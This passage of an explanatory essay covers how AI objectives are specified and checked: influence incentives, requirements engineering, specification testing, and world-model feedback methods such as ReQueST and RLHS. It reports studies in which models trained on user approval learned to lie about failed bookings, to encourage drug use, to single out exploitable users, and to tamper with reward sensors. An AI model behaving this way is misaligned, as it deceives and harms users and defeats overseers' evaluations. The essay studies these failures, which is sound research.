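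In their illustration, an agent can reach a melting ice cream by a long path for a reward of 1 or by a short path for a reward of 10, but a person is standing on the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river. With a path-specific objective, the agent plans as if the person will stay put, so it takes the long path. If the person falls in by accident, it takes the short path.

Farquhar and colleagues also simulated recommender systems with ten types of user and ten types of article, in which users grew more interested in whatever they saw. Path-specific objectives slowed the drift in users' preferences without meaningfully reducing accuracy, but didn't stop it. Even random recommendations caused some drift. They conclude that removing the incentive is enough only where unintended side effects are unlikely to do harm, which is hard to prove. Beyond a single time step, experiments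 can't identify the path-specific effects without further assumptions, so designers usually have to estimate them from a simulation or a rule of thumb.

### Training on users' approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used approval as the reward in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that had already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Within a few rounds, the model began to behave harmfully. It learned to say that a flight booking had succeeded when it had failed. In therapy-style conversations, it encouraged drug use and violence if the user would reward that.

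In the case closest to the radio station, users were undecided about something harmful, such as trying a cigarette. The simulation assumed that those who tried it would enjoy it at first and rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, which greatly increased the share of users who went ahead. Williams and colleagues admit that this set-up is unrealistic.

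In another version of the therapy conversations, only 2% of users would reward harmful replies. The model learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and behaved properly with nearly everyone else. Its scores on standard tests of sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxicity were no worse than before training. Mixing in safety data had little effect, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Filtering out conversations that another model judged harmful often helped, but in the booking conversations the model stopped lying about bookings and started talking users out of travelling instead.

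The users were simulated, the conversations lasted one or two turns, and the models are small by current standards. The largest, from Google's Gemma 2 family, had 27 billion parameters. More recent studies with real people instead measure how an agreeable system affects its users.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports a study in which people interacted live with an AI. On the study's rating scale, participants who got sycophantic replies were 1.06 points more convinced than the others that they were in the right, and 0.51 points less willing to repair the relationship in question. They also rated the replies 0.38 points higher and were 0.51 points more inclined to use the AI again. Nobody trained a model on these ratings, but a company that did would be rewarding replies that also shifted people's judgement of their own conduct.

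*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), whose title states its conclusion, followed this up with five preregistered studies and 3,075 participants. One study randomly assigned people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or to no AI at all, and tracked their attitudes to their relationships over time. The group without AI shows how people's attitudes develop when the system is absent, which is a baseline that the formal definitions of influence assume is available.

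### Influence that people would welcome

One objection is that people's values *should* change. A good music teacher changes some pupils' tastes, and some people see a therapist to stop wanting something. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) criticises alignment methods for treating values as static, both when developers fix a set of values and when a personalised assistant aims at a user's current preferences.

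The objection to permanently freezing January's tastes is sound, but it doesn't justify scoring a system by whatever tastes it produces, since that standard rewards the music teacher and the conspiracy theorist alike. Carroll and colleagues show that a new story can make Bob's conversion look desirable without changing the mathematics. The formula alone therefore can't determine which influence is legitimate.

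*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) finds the same difficulty in people's moral judgements. A system should probably follow someone's later answers if they changed because she was working out what she thinks. Other changes might be worth ignoring, and telling the two kinds apart requires knowing what caused them. The station can at least ask its listeners in January whether they want it to broaden their tastes, and in what direction. Their answers may conflict with what they say in December, but the owners will then have deliberately chosen which answers count.

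### What a diagram can rule out

Designers can partly check before deployment whether an objective gives a system a reason to influence people. They draw a causal influence diagram, which has nodes for the system's decision, its reward and the things in between, with arrows showing which of these may affect which. For the station, one path runs from the schedule to the listeners' approval and then to the reward. Another passes through the listeners' tastes before reaching their approval.

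*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) explains this kind of incentive with a hypothetical choice. Suppose the system could set its effect on listeners' tastes separately from all its other effects. If that choice would affect its score, the system has an incentive to control their tastes. Such an incentive requires a path of arrows from the decision through tastes to the reward. The station can remove that path by replacing the December survey with a fixed model of January's tastes, as long as December's tastes affect the reward in no other way.

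Everitt and colleagues stress that a diagram can rule out an incentive but cannot confirm one, because an arrow means only that an effect is possible. Finding out whether the station's system would gain by changing tastes requires estimating figures like the 0.7 and 0.9, and studies such as the one with the no-AI group can help.

The check also depends on the diagram including all the arrows. A travel company that trains its system on thumbs-up ratings might draw a path from a successful booking to a satisfied customer, but leave out the arrow from the system's message to what the customer believes about the booking. The diagram would then show no incentive to lie. Williams and colleagues' model learned to use that missing path within a few rounds of training.

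## Checking formal specifications and tests

The travel company's diagram gave the wrong answer because it left out a fact about customers. Formal specifications can go wrong in the same way, even when their mathematics is correct. Software engineers have a good way of separating what they can prove mathematically from what they have to find out about the world.

### Requirements, specifications and domain knowledge

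Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson set out the standard account in *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering* (1997). They distinguish the machine, the computer system to be built, from the environment, the part of the world that matters to the project. A requirement is a condition on the environment, such as "the lake is safe to swim in on 1 July". According to Zave, the environment is "the only thing" that matters when it comes to requirements.

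"Specification" has a narrow meaning here. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, describes it as a restricted kind of requirement that tells programmers enough to build the machine without knowing anything more about the environment. The lake controller's specification can mention sensor readings and pump commands, but not swimmers falling ill, because the controller can't detect that.

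Facts about the environment have to fill the gap. If $K$ is this domain knowledge, $S$ the specification and $R$ the requirement, then the engineers need

$$K,\,S\vdash R,$$

which means that $K$ and $S$ together logically imply $R$. Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023), in *A reference model for requirements engineering*, call this the Zave–Jackson validation formula. $K$ is a description and $R$ is a wish, so if the world doesn't match them, $K$ is wrong but $R$ isn't.

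At the lake, $S$ might be "keep every reading on 1 July below 200". To get from $S$ to $R$, the engineer needs $K$ to include the assumption "if the readings are below 200, the lake is safe to swim in". Toxic algae can make that assumption false. Validation therefore involves checking both $R$ and $K$. Only the manager can say whether $R$ is what she wants, but anyone with a microscope and last summer's water samples can look for errors in $K$ in January, months before the July readings.

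A specification must also link its symbols to the lake. Zave and Jackson do this with *designations*, which the University of Waterloo's *Terminology* defines as informal descriptions of what the basic formal terms mean. A designation for $b_t$ might read "bacteria per 100 ml under the bathing platform in hour $t$". This is in plain English, so if "under the bathing platform" is unclear, more rigorous formulas won't clarify it.

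### An aircraft on a wet runway

Jackson's best-known example of faulty domain knowledge concerns reverse thrust, which slows an aircraft after landing by turning the engines' thrust forwards. Pilots need it on the runway, but it can be disastrous in the air. (In 1991 a Lauda Air Boeing 767 crashed in Thailand after a reverser opened in flight.) So the requirement is that reverse thrust is available exactly when the aircraft is moving on the runway. The software can't detect a runway, but it does receive pulses from a sensor on the wheels:

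- $K_1$: the sensor sends pulses if and only if the wheels are turning.
- $K_2$: the wheels are turning if and only if the aircraft is moving on the runway.
- $S$: reverse thrust is available if and only if the sensor sends pulses.

A one-line proof shows that these three statements imply the requirement. But on a wet runway, an aircraft can slide on a film of water without its wheels turning. $K_2$ is then false, and the pilot has no reverse thrust, even though the software meets its specification and the proof is correct.

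The system on the Lufthansa Airbus A320 that ran off the end of a runway in Warsaw on 14 September 1993 was different, though people often tell this story about it. *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw, 1994) states that reverse thrust required at least 6,300 kg on each main landing gear, to compress the shock absorbers, and didn't depend on the wheels turning. The ground spoilers, which are panels on the wings, required either the same compression or a wheel speed above 72 knots on both sides. Only the wheel brakes depended on wheel speed alone.

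The crew had received a warning of wind shear and came in about 20 knots faster than recommended for the aircraft's weight. The right wheels touched down 770 metres along the runway. The left wheels touched down nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres, with 1,275 metres of runway remaining. The spoilers and reversers deployed only then, and the wheel brakes engaged about four seconds later. In heavy rain and with a strong tailwind, the aircraft left the runway at 72 knots and hit an embankment. One of the pilots and a passenger died.

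The false assumption was that an aircraft on the runway has its weight on both main landing gears. Jackson describes the structure of the problem correctly but names the wrong sensor, although slow wheels did delay the brakes.

It is less clear how much the logic contributed to the accident. The official finding, which Ladkin (1996) quotes in full, puts the crew's decisions first. It adds that design features limited their use of the brakes and that the manual had too little information about longer landing distances. Ladkin had suggested a possible failure of requirements specification, but he also reports that Clive Leyman, who had worked on the A320's landing gear, disagreed. Leyman's *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence* (1996) calculates the landing in detail. According to Ladkin's summary, Leyman found that the wings were producing too much lift at that speed for the switches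 to close, and that the aircraft would probably have overrun the runway even without sliding on water.

Leyman's analysis may clear the designers of blame, since they could reasonably expect crews to land more slowly, but it doesn't make the assumption true. Test pilots could have checked it without any braking software by landing on one side's wheels first and recording the load on each strut, if someone had thought to ask for that test.

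### Checks that need no finished system

Computers can also check the specification itself for faults before anyone builds the system. Suppose the lake controller has the rules "whenever the stream is clean, the sluice is open" and "the sluice is closed every night".

A *consistency* check looks for at least one possible history that satisfies all the rules. It catches outright contradictions, such as one rule that a pump must never run and another that it must run on Mondays. The two sluice rules pass because both hold in a history where the stream happens to be dirty every night.

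The controller doesn't choose when the stream is clean, though. A *realisability* check asks whether any system could satisfy the rules whatever the environment does. It treats the specification as a game in which the environment sets the state of the stream and the system sets the position of the sluice. No system can satisfy these rules if the stream is clean on even one night, so they are unrealisable. The check also catches rules that require foresight, such as "close the sluice the day before every spill". Amir Pnueli and Roni Rosner showed in 1989 that an algorithm can decide whether a specification in temporal logic is realisable, but its running time can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the formula. Later algorithms are much faster for restricted kinds of formula.

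Engineers often repair an unrealisable specification by adding an assumption, such as "*if* the stream is never clean at night, both rules hold." The new specification passes the check, but a conditional is also true when its first half is false. A controller that can stir up mud in the stream could satisfy the specification by dirtying the water every night. An engineer would have to notice separately that the system can influence what the assumption describes.

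A related fault is *vacuity*, where a formula holds for a trivial reason. Suppose the rule is "whenever the algae alarm sounds, the pump is off", or $\Box(a\to p)$, and nobody has connected the alarm in the design. A model checker, a program that tests a formula against every possible run of a design, will report that the rule holds. To expose the problem, it can replace $p$ with something impossible:

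$$\Box(a\to \text{false}).$$

This formula is true only if the alarm never sounds. If the design also satisfies it, the original rule holds regardless of what the pump does.

In *Efficient Detection of Vacuity in Temporal Model Checking* (2001), Ilan Beer and colleagues at IBM described an efficient way to detect formulas that hold trivially. They reported that typically 20% of formulas did so in the first verification runs on a new hardware design, and that in their experience this always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the model of the environment. Their check needs a model of the design, but not a finished chip. Later researchers defined versions that need only the specification.

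Vacuity checking can't find a rule that is wrong but not trivial. The A320's braking rule required both landing-gear struts to be compressed. This condition was true on ordinary landings and false for nine seconds during a landing in Warsaw, so the rule would have passed the check.

The remaining method is to generate examples that satisfy the specification and show them to its author. *The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985) describes a case where this would help. A programmer specifies a factoring program that, given $C$, must produce $A$ and $B$ such that $A\times B=C$. She proves her program correct and gives it 14, expecting 2 and 7, but it returns 1 and 14. She then adds to the specification that neither answer may be 1, and the next version can return −1 and −14.

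A tool that lists small solutions would have shown her both pairs before she wrote any code. Alloy, a specification language by Daniel Jackson, includes such a tool, which searches all cases up to a size the user chooses. These tools catch mistakes that a specification's author would recognise on sight. They miss mistakes that appear only in larger cases, and anything the specification has no terms for. For example, if no variable refers to fish, the tool can show the manager a reading of 3 but not that fish have died.

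### Scoring a specification against tests

People who ask an AI system for code often write no specification. *Intent Formalization*, from March 2026, gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from a list. For [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], this could mean keeping one 2, which gives [1, 2, 3, 4], or dropping every number that repeats, which gives [1, 3, 4]. Intent formalisation means automatically translating such requests into something a computer can check.

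Specifications range from partial to complete. A single test, such as "this input should give [1, 3, 4]", is enough to settle the question about duplicates. A code contract is a condition that the program checks as it runs, for example that every number in the output occurred exactly once in the input. Logical contracts can cover all possible inputs, but a verifier must prove that the code satisfies them. Some specialised languages allow specifications so complete that a tool can generate the code from them. One such system, 3DGen, has produced verified parsers for 20 standard network formats.

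A generated specification may itself be wrong, so *Intent Formalization* recommends scoring it in two ways against a set of tests $T$, each of which pairs an input $i$ with a correct output $o$. The specification is *sound* on $T$ if it accepts every pair. Its *completeness* is the share of wrong outputs it rejects, where a program makes the wrong outputs by altering the right ones:

$$\text{completeness}=\frac{\text{altered pairs }(i,o')\text{ that the specification rejects}}{\text{all altered pairs}}.$$

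Neither score needs the finished program. Consider a specification for finding the elements that two lists share. GPT-4 wrote one which required that every element of the result occur in both lists and that the result contain no repeats. Expert reviewers labelled it "strong". The table applies it to the lists [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4], with four wrong outputs made up for illustration:

| Output | Correct? | GPT-4's specification | Corrected specification |
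|---|---|---|---|
| [2, 3] | yes | accepts | accepts |
| [2, 3, 4] | no | rejects | rejects |
| [2, 2, 3] | no | rejects | rejects |
| [2] | no | accepts | rejects |
| [ ] | no | accepts | rejects |

Both versions are sound on this test, but the first has a completeness of only 50% because it does not require the result to contain *all* the shared elements. A program that always returns an empty list would satisfy it. The correction changes "if" to "if and only if". The same automated scoring found three other specifications that people had mislabelled and two with copy-paste errors.

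Both scores depend on the tests, however. If no test includes a repeated element, the scores can't show whether the user wants [2] or [2, 2] from two lists that each contain 2 twice. The altered outputs also have to resemble mistakes that real programs make.

TiCoder, an interactive system, looks for the missing tests. It generates several candidate programs from a request, finds inputs for which their outputs differ, and prompts the user to say which output is right. In a controlled study with 15 professional developers, TiCoder raised the share of AI-generated code they evaluated correctly from 40% to 84% and significantly reduced their reported mental load. The study was small and used benchmark problems. The method can't reveal a misunderstanding that all the candidates share, because their outputs then don't differ.

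### VeriSpecGen

*Intent-aligned Formal Specification Synthesis via Traceable Refinement* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents VeriSpecGen, a system that automates the process further. It turns an English description of a programming problem into preconditions and postconditions in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs.

First, a language model splits the description into requirements, each with one testable property. For "find the most frequent element", the requirements are that the list isn't empty, that no other element occurs more often than the one returned, and that ties follow a set rule. The model then writes tests for each requirement, including correct answers to accept, and wrong answers and invalid inputs to reject. A reference program supplies the correct answers, and the system records which requirement each test belongs to.

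Next, the model writes a specification, and Lean's automatic prover tries to prove or disprove that the specification handles each test correctly. Another language model judges the tests that the prover can't settle. Suppose the list is [1, 2] and the tie rule selects 2, but the specification also accepts 1. The failed test belongs to the tie rule, so the model repairs that clause and leaves the others alone. Once the specification passes every test, the model writes adversarial tests, and if the specification fails any of them, another round begins.

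Ye and colleagues measured how often the final specification passed the official evaluation of VERINA, a benchmark whose own tests the system didn't see. They also removed parts of the method to find out which ones mattered:

| Method | Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no checking | 59.0% | 29.3% |
| The model criticises and revises its own draft | 72.2% | 27.0% |
| Tests, but no split into requirements | 73.8% | 20.9% |
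| Everything except adversarial tests | 81.0% | 48.9% |
| Full method | 86.6% | 50.3% |

The weaker model got worse when it had tests but wasn't told which requirement a failure belonged to. Splitting the description helps the repairs, and it would also give a person a short list of English statements, which are much easier to read than Lean.

The reference program is the weak point because, in this evaluation, a language model wrote it from the same description. If the model misreads the description when it writes the program and again when it lists the requirements, the tests will confirm the misreading. Ye and colleagues suggest human feedback as one possible replacement for the program. VERINA's hidden tests provide an independent check on the benchmark, but a user with a new problem has none.

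### Tests that experts wrote

Audits of coding benchmarks give some idea of how good human-written tests are. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 tasks from real open-source projects, and a solution counts as correct if it passes the project's tests. In 2024, OpenAI had 93 software developers screen a larger set of tasks to remove those with unfair tests or unclear descriptions.

In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 surviving tasks that models often failed. At least 59.4% had flawed tests. In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow and rejected working solutions over details of how they were written. For example, a test might call a function by a name that the task description never mentions. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't ask for. In July 2026, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a newer and harder benchmark, are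 broken.

The 59.4% flaw rate doesn't apply to all of SWE-bench Verified, because OpenAI chose tasks that were likely to be flawed. But even if all the other tasks were perfect, 82 of the 500 would be flawed, or 16%, despite professional screening. The maintainers wrote the tests to check their own fixes, and the tests did that well. The trouble started when the benchmark used those tests to judge everyone else's fixes.

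Checking tasks that models fail tends to reveal tests that reject good solutions. Tests that accept bad solutions make models look successful, so someone has to search for them deliberately. In 2023, Jiawei Liu and colleagues did so for HumanEval, an older benchmark of short programs, by expanding its tests about eightyfold. Models' pass rates fell by up to 28.9%.

People found both kinds of fault largely because models had already attempted the tasks. A benchmark's owners can then fix the tests and run the models again, but the lake's manager cannot try again once 1 July has passed.

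### What a proof leaves out

In October 1960, an American early-warning station in Greenland reported a large Soviet missile attack. Its radar had picked up reflections from the rising moon. The officers assessing the threat decided that an attack was unlikely, partly because the system was new and Khrushchev was in New York.

Smith argues that no proof would have prevented the incident. Designers write both the specification and the program in terms of a model of the world that leaves some things out. A proof shows that the program and specification are compatible, but it can't show that the model fits the world, because neither text contains anything the model left out. Smith thinks computer scientists should call the result "relative consistency" instead of "correctness". He adds that simulations have the same limit, since they run on the model too.

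In Zave and Jackson's terms, proving that $K$ and $S$ imply $R$ gives no evidence that $K$ is true. But to use their formula, an engineer must write $K$ down, and a colleague might then ask whether it accounts for the moon. Smith, however, doubts that anyone can write down everything relevant. He imagines a contract for a refrigerator that must stay between 3 and 6 degrees, use at most 200 watts and hold half a cubic metre. A cold plastic bag could satisfy it, as could a refrigerator that fires projectiles when somebody opens the door. A good refrigerator would violate it if the customer put a running toaster inside.

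James Fetzer made a related argument about the machine itself in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). A proof can establish what a program does on an abstract machine defined by rules. Whether a physical computer follows those rules is an empirical question, so no proof can guarantee what will happen when someone runs the program.

Peter Ladkin accepts that proofs don't cover hardware but thinks engineers can allow for this. For example, they can prove that either the hardware has failed or the output is the greatest common divisor. If the output is wrong, they know to call a hardware engineer. He rejects Smith's claim that every specification depends on a model that distorts its subject. A statement that his jacket is red can leave out its size and still be exactly true. He also argues that if people could access the world only through models, they could never tell a good model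 from a bad one. He thinks engineers can prove that the requirements themselves are right for some systems, such as those that compute a mathematical function.

Ladkin is right that Smith's conclusion is too general, but his jacket example works better for descriptions than for objectives. "The jacket is red" is true whatever the jacket's size, but "a red jacket" on a shopping list also allows one that fits a toddler, just as Fiona's "a fish" allowed a minnow. Ladkin agrees that requirements are the weak point for systems such as drug dispensers and missile warnings, where it may be impossible to establish precisely whether the requirements match people's intentions, and the lake example is a case of the same kind.

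### Undecidability

Some writers go further and claim that it is mathematically impossible to check whether an AI system is aligned with what people want. They usually base this on Rice's theorem, from 1953. The theorem covers any property of a program's input-output behaviour that some programs have and others lack, such as "never outputs a dose above 5 kg". It shows that no algorithm can correctly determine for every program whether it has that property.

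Rice's theorem concerns *arbitrary* programs, including ones that may run forever with unlimited memory, and an algorithm that must *always* answer yes or no. An engineer can therefore avoid this limit by writing restricted programs, or by using a checker that sometimes answers "don't know" and rejecting any program it can't settle. The limiter on the dosing pump is a few lines of code with one comparison, and Rice's theorem doesn't prevent her from proving it safe.

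Gabriel Melo and colleagues apply the theorem to AI in *Machines That Halt Resolve the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2025). They conclude that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary model satisfies a given alignment condition, but that developers can build models from components already proved to satisfy it. They also want every model to be guaranteed to halt.

*The Alignment Trap* (2025), by Jasper Yao, argues that verifying the safety of a sufficiently expressive system is coNP-complete. In problems of this class, a counterexample can be confirmed quickly, but every known method for ruling out all counterexamples takes exponential time in the worst case. That would be a serious obstacle for large networks, but the problem would still be decidable, since a computer with enough time could solve it.

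All these results start from an exactly stated condition, so they are about verification. Whether the condition captures what the manager wants isn't a property of any program's behaviour, so Rice's theorem doesn't apply to that question.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, combines most of the methods above. It proposes a world model, a safety specification that states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier. The verifier produces a proof, which others can audit, that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. This is close to Zave and Jackson's formula, with the world model as $K$ and the safety specification as $R$. The guarantee may be a probability, such as at most a one-in-a-million chance of an unacceptable effect.

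The world model doesn't have to predict exactly what will happen. Suppose treatment halves the lake's bacteria count each night, and the stream then adds some amount $u_t$, which is never more than 80:

$$x_{t+1}=\tfrac12 x_t+u_t,\qquad 0\le u_t\le 80.$$

If the count is at most 160 today, it is at most $80+80=160$ tomorrow. So a lake that starts at 100 will never exceed 160, which is below the limit of 200. The proof covers every possible sequence of inflows up to 80, so it doesn't require a weather forecast.

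The slurry tank then bursts and adds 500. The proof is still valid, but its assumption is now false, and the count is 580 instead of 160. Stating the assumption explicitly is still useful, because a sensor on the stream can detect an inflow above 80 as it happens. The operator then knows that the guarantee no longer applies and can close the beach.

Critics doubt that such models exist for the dangers people worry about most. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that proofs hold for symbols and not for the physical world, and that nobody can model the relevant parts of the world accurately enough. Proving that a DNA sequence is harmless, for example, would require a far better model of human biology than any available. He adds that engineers would need detailed measurements of the world's present state to apply the proof.

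Defenders such as Nora Ammann reply that the proposal offers bounds on risk relative to stated assumptions rather than certainty, and that a world model can be deliberately cautious where knowledge is poor. The lake model is cautious in this way. But a model that allows for every inflow a burst tank could cause may leave the controller with no plan that can be proved safe. Similarly, a cautious verifier for DNA might have to reject nearly everything.

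Work on the proposal has concentrated on narrower systems. In 2024 ARIA, a British government research agency, launched Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme directed by Dalrymple. It aimed at applications such as electricity grids, where engineers already have good models and agreed limits on voltage and frequency. Bengio and colleagues reported that the approach cannot yet be applied to frontier systems.

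Better verifiers and language models that write specifications may change that, and VeriSpecGen's results suggest that part of the work is getting easier. Somebody would still have to check the world model and the safety specification.

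## Asking people to judge predicted outcomes

The manager may dislike the result even if a correct proof shows that the controller meets its specification. The engineer could instead use the world model to show her a predicted July and ask whether it is what she meant. He already did this in words when he described the lake with the dead fish, but he had to think of the fish first. A program that searches the world model for high-scoring outcomes might find that lake even if no one had imagined it.

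The procedure is a loop:

1. The world model generates trajectories, which are predicted sequences of states and actions.
2. A program or a person chooses which of them to show.
3. A reviewer labels them or says which of two is better.
4. The engineers revise the objective to fit these judgements and start again.

### Four kinds of query

Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) built such a loop, called ReQueST, in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*. The system first explores at random. Neural networks then learn from the records which starting states are likely and what follows each action, so they can give any trajectory $\tau$ a likelihood $p(\tau)$. The reward model is a group of four networks that label each step good, unsafe or neutral, and each label carries a fixed reward.

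To find something worth showing, the program solves

$$\tau_{\text{query}}=\arg\max_\tau\;\big[J(\tau)+\lambda\log p(\tau)\big].$$

The term $J$ estimates how useful the user's labels would be, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the program prefers realistic trajectories. ReQueST uses four versions of $J$, and in a car-racing video game they produced different clips:

| What the program searches for | Purpose | Typical clip in the racing game |
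|---|---|---|
| Most disagreement among the four networks | Settle what the reward model is unsure about | The car drives to the edge of the road and slows down |
| Highest predicted reward | Expose behaviour that the reward model overrates | The car follows the road and takes a bend |
| Lowest predicted reward | Collect examples of unsafe behaviour | The car leaves the road as fast as it can |
| Greatest difference from earlier clips | Cover unfamiliar behaviour | The car stands still |

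The user labels the clips, the networks retrain, and the program makes new clips. The user can stop when the best-rated clips look good, the worst-rated look bad, and the clips the networks rate differently are also hard for a person to judge. In the lake example, the search for the highest reward is the most likely to find the dead fish.

### What the experiments found

Reddy and colleagues used simulated users, programs that answered from the true reward function. In one task, an agent had to reach a goal on a square map and avoid a trap in the upper right. It started in the lower left, far from the trap, during training and in the upper right during the test. ReQueST's reward model recognised all of the unsafe states, and its agent never entered one. In two comparison methods, the simulated users judged only places that an agent had reached in training. Those methods' reward models recognised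 none of the unsafe states, and their agents had a failure rate of 75%.

In the same task, asking the user about queries exposed a bad objective. The goal lay up and to the right, so the first examples suggested that moving in that direction was good. The early reward model therefore gave its highest scores to the upper right corner, well past the goal. The search for high rewards produced queries in that corner, the user labelled them neutral, and later queries moved to the goal.

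The navigation result is less impressive than it sounds, because the simulator already contained what the test required. The researchers wrote it by hand, and with $\lambda=0$ a query could show any point on the map, whether or not the agent could get there, so the user was more or less labelling a map. The same was true of another test, in which the reward model had to handle handwritten digits missing from its training environment, but the program that generated the queries had already learned from all ten digits.

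Car racing is a fairer test because its simulator learned from images. ReQueST did better than both alternatives in that game too, and across the three tasks its final performance was at least twice as good as theirs. On the digits and the map, ReQueST did only as well as the alternatives or worse when the test conditions matched the training conditions.

### The same method with human judges

*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) replaced the simulated users with people. The agent walks around a small 3D arena and tries to eat three apples, one of them behind a gate. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring the arena, with instructions to stay safe, and a network learned from their recordings to predict the camera images. Contractors then spent 10 hours watching predicted clips and drawing a curve for each clip to rate every moment.

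In one version, the agent could fall off the edge of the arena. The ReQueST agent ate two apples on average, compared with one for an agent that moved at random. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent ate all three, but even in its best case it fell off more than 900 times before learning not to. Training with ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe events, all of them mistakes the contractors made while exploring.

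Another version resembles the problem with the lake's sensor. The ordinary agent's reward depended on the distance between two blocks in the arena. That agent pushed the blocks apart, which kept its reward high, and it could barely do the task. Only the ReQueST agent could do it. However, the contractors knew to give low scores near the blocks, and Rahtz and colleagues warn that future systems may tamper in ways people can't recognise.

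The judgements were also a proxy. Contractors were told to draw a higher curve as the agent got closer to an apple, so the best policy would have been to walk up to one and stay there. The researchers noticed this and added a bonus for eating the apple.

### Driving in the simulator and ranking imagined pandemics

*Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026) criticises ReQueST because its search is slow and the user has to wait through many rounds of it. In the paper's method, DROPJ, a person produces the trajectories instead, by playing the racing game inside the learned simulator for a few minutes and occasionally crashing on purpose. The program cuts the recording into clips, and the person picks the one they prefer from each pair and says whether safety was the reason. A preference based on safety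 can count as certain (1), for example, while an ordinary preference counts as 0.75.

In experiments with real users, Kazantzidis and colleagues found that this greatly reduced computing time and that the safety reasons could make the agent safer, though it sometimes performed worse as a result. But unlike ReQueST, DROPJ does not search for behaviour that the reward model scores too highly, so a person controlling the simulator will mostly show failures she has already thought of.

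*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) describes EARS, a method that doesn't need a simulator. Two language models discuss a task and agree on a short list of measurable features. For pandemic rules, these might be the number of critical cases and the strictness of the lockdown. The program then makes up total values for these features in two imagined outcomes and asks which outcome is better. One might have few critical cases under a long, strict lockdown, and the other more cases under looser rules. The program picks pairs on which the remaining candidate reward functions disagree, and the two outcomes differ in at most two features.

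In one test on insulin doses for diabetes, a language model judged the pairs using a written description of the aims. The rank correlation between the resulting reward function and the true one on real trajectories was 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement. When a language model wrote the reward function directly from the same description, the correlation was 0.27. In one traffic test, however, EARS did worse than having a language model write the reward function directly.

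No one has judged EARS's outcomes yet, and many of them may be physically impossible. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues leave open whether people can reason sensibly about such outcomes. The manager could probably say whether she prefers 30 open days with 150 dead fish to 20 open days with no dead fish, even if no dose would produce either outcome.

### Video models as simulators

Engineers can now simulate robots in realistic video. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) uses a version of Google's video generator Veo to predict how a robot will behave, including in scenes edited to add hazards, so that engineers can look for dangerous behaviour before they run the hardware. People still judge a predicted outcome here, but they do so to evaluate a finished policy rather than to revise an objective.

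*No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of ways to check robots, points out that someone reviewing a predicted video has to judge whether the robot in it succeeds and whether the video is faithful to what the real robot would do. If the video shows a success where the real robot would fail, the policy looks better than it is. A realistic video may also show something the robot can't do. *Achieve What You Imagined* (2026) therefore treats a predicted video only as a proposal and uses a second model to estimate what the robot's actual movements would lead to.

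Researchers need real outcomes to check such predictions. *Physical AI* (2026), another survey, reports that the Veo study used more than 1,600 real trials of eight versions of the robot's policy. The Veo researchers report that the simulator ranked policies accurately on tasks that involve picking up and putting down objects. The lake's engineer can run a small version of this check by having his model predict last July from last January's data, though this tests the model only on ordinary doses.

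### Rating advice after its consequences

A reviewer who judges an action or a piece of advice before its results are known has to guess what they will be. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) points out that an AI system can influence this guess. For example, a shopping chatbot can earn a good rating by telling a customer that a television has 8K resolution when it doesn't, because the customer finds out only after buying it.

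Let $s$ be the true state of affairs, such as which televisions have 8K, and $U(s)$ the value to the user of what she goes on to do. An immediate rating reflects

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim b}[U(s)],$$

where $b$ is what she believes after the conversation. Liang and colleagues replace it with

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim P}[U(s)],$$

where $P$ comes from a world model that doesn't take the chatbot's claims as input. In practice, the world model simulates what happens after the user acts on the advice, and the rater sees this before giving a rating. The chatbot can change $b$ by lying but can't change $P$, so it gains nothing by raising false hopes. The world model may still be wrong, but the chatbot has no incentive to make it worse.

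They trained small language models to advise on shopping, restaurants and university courses, and used a larger model as the user, the rater and the world model. Satisfaction rose during training with immediate ratings while the real value to users fell, but both rose when the ratings used simulated hindsight.

Then 200 people tried the shopping chatbots. Each person had a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and could learn about the products only by asking the chatbot. A purchase that failed the requirement scored −1, buying nothing scored 0, and a suitable purchase scored up to 1 depending on its price. Afterwards, buyers learned whether the product met their requirement, rated the chatbot again, and decided whether to keep the product.

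| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings are nearly identical, so a company that collected only those would have had no reason to prefer the honest chatbot.

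This is good evidence for showing people consequences, but the setting was easy. A table listed the true features of every product, so the simulated outcome could be right about the fact that mattered, and there is no such table for July's water. Liang and colleagues also say that a simple simulation may not be enough for long chains of events. And the method wouldn't help the radio station, because simulated listeners who had come to like shouting matches would rate them highly in hindsight too.

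### A prediction six months ahead

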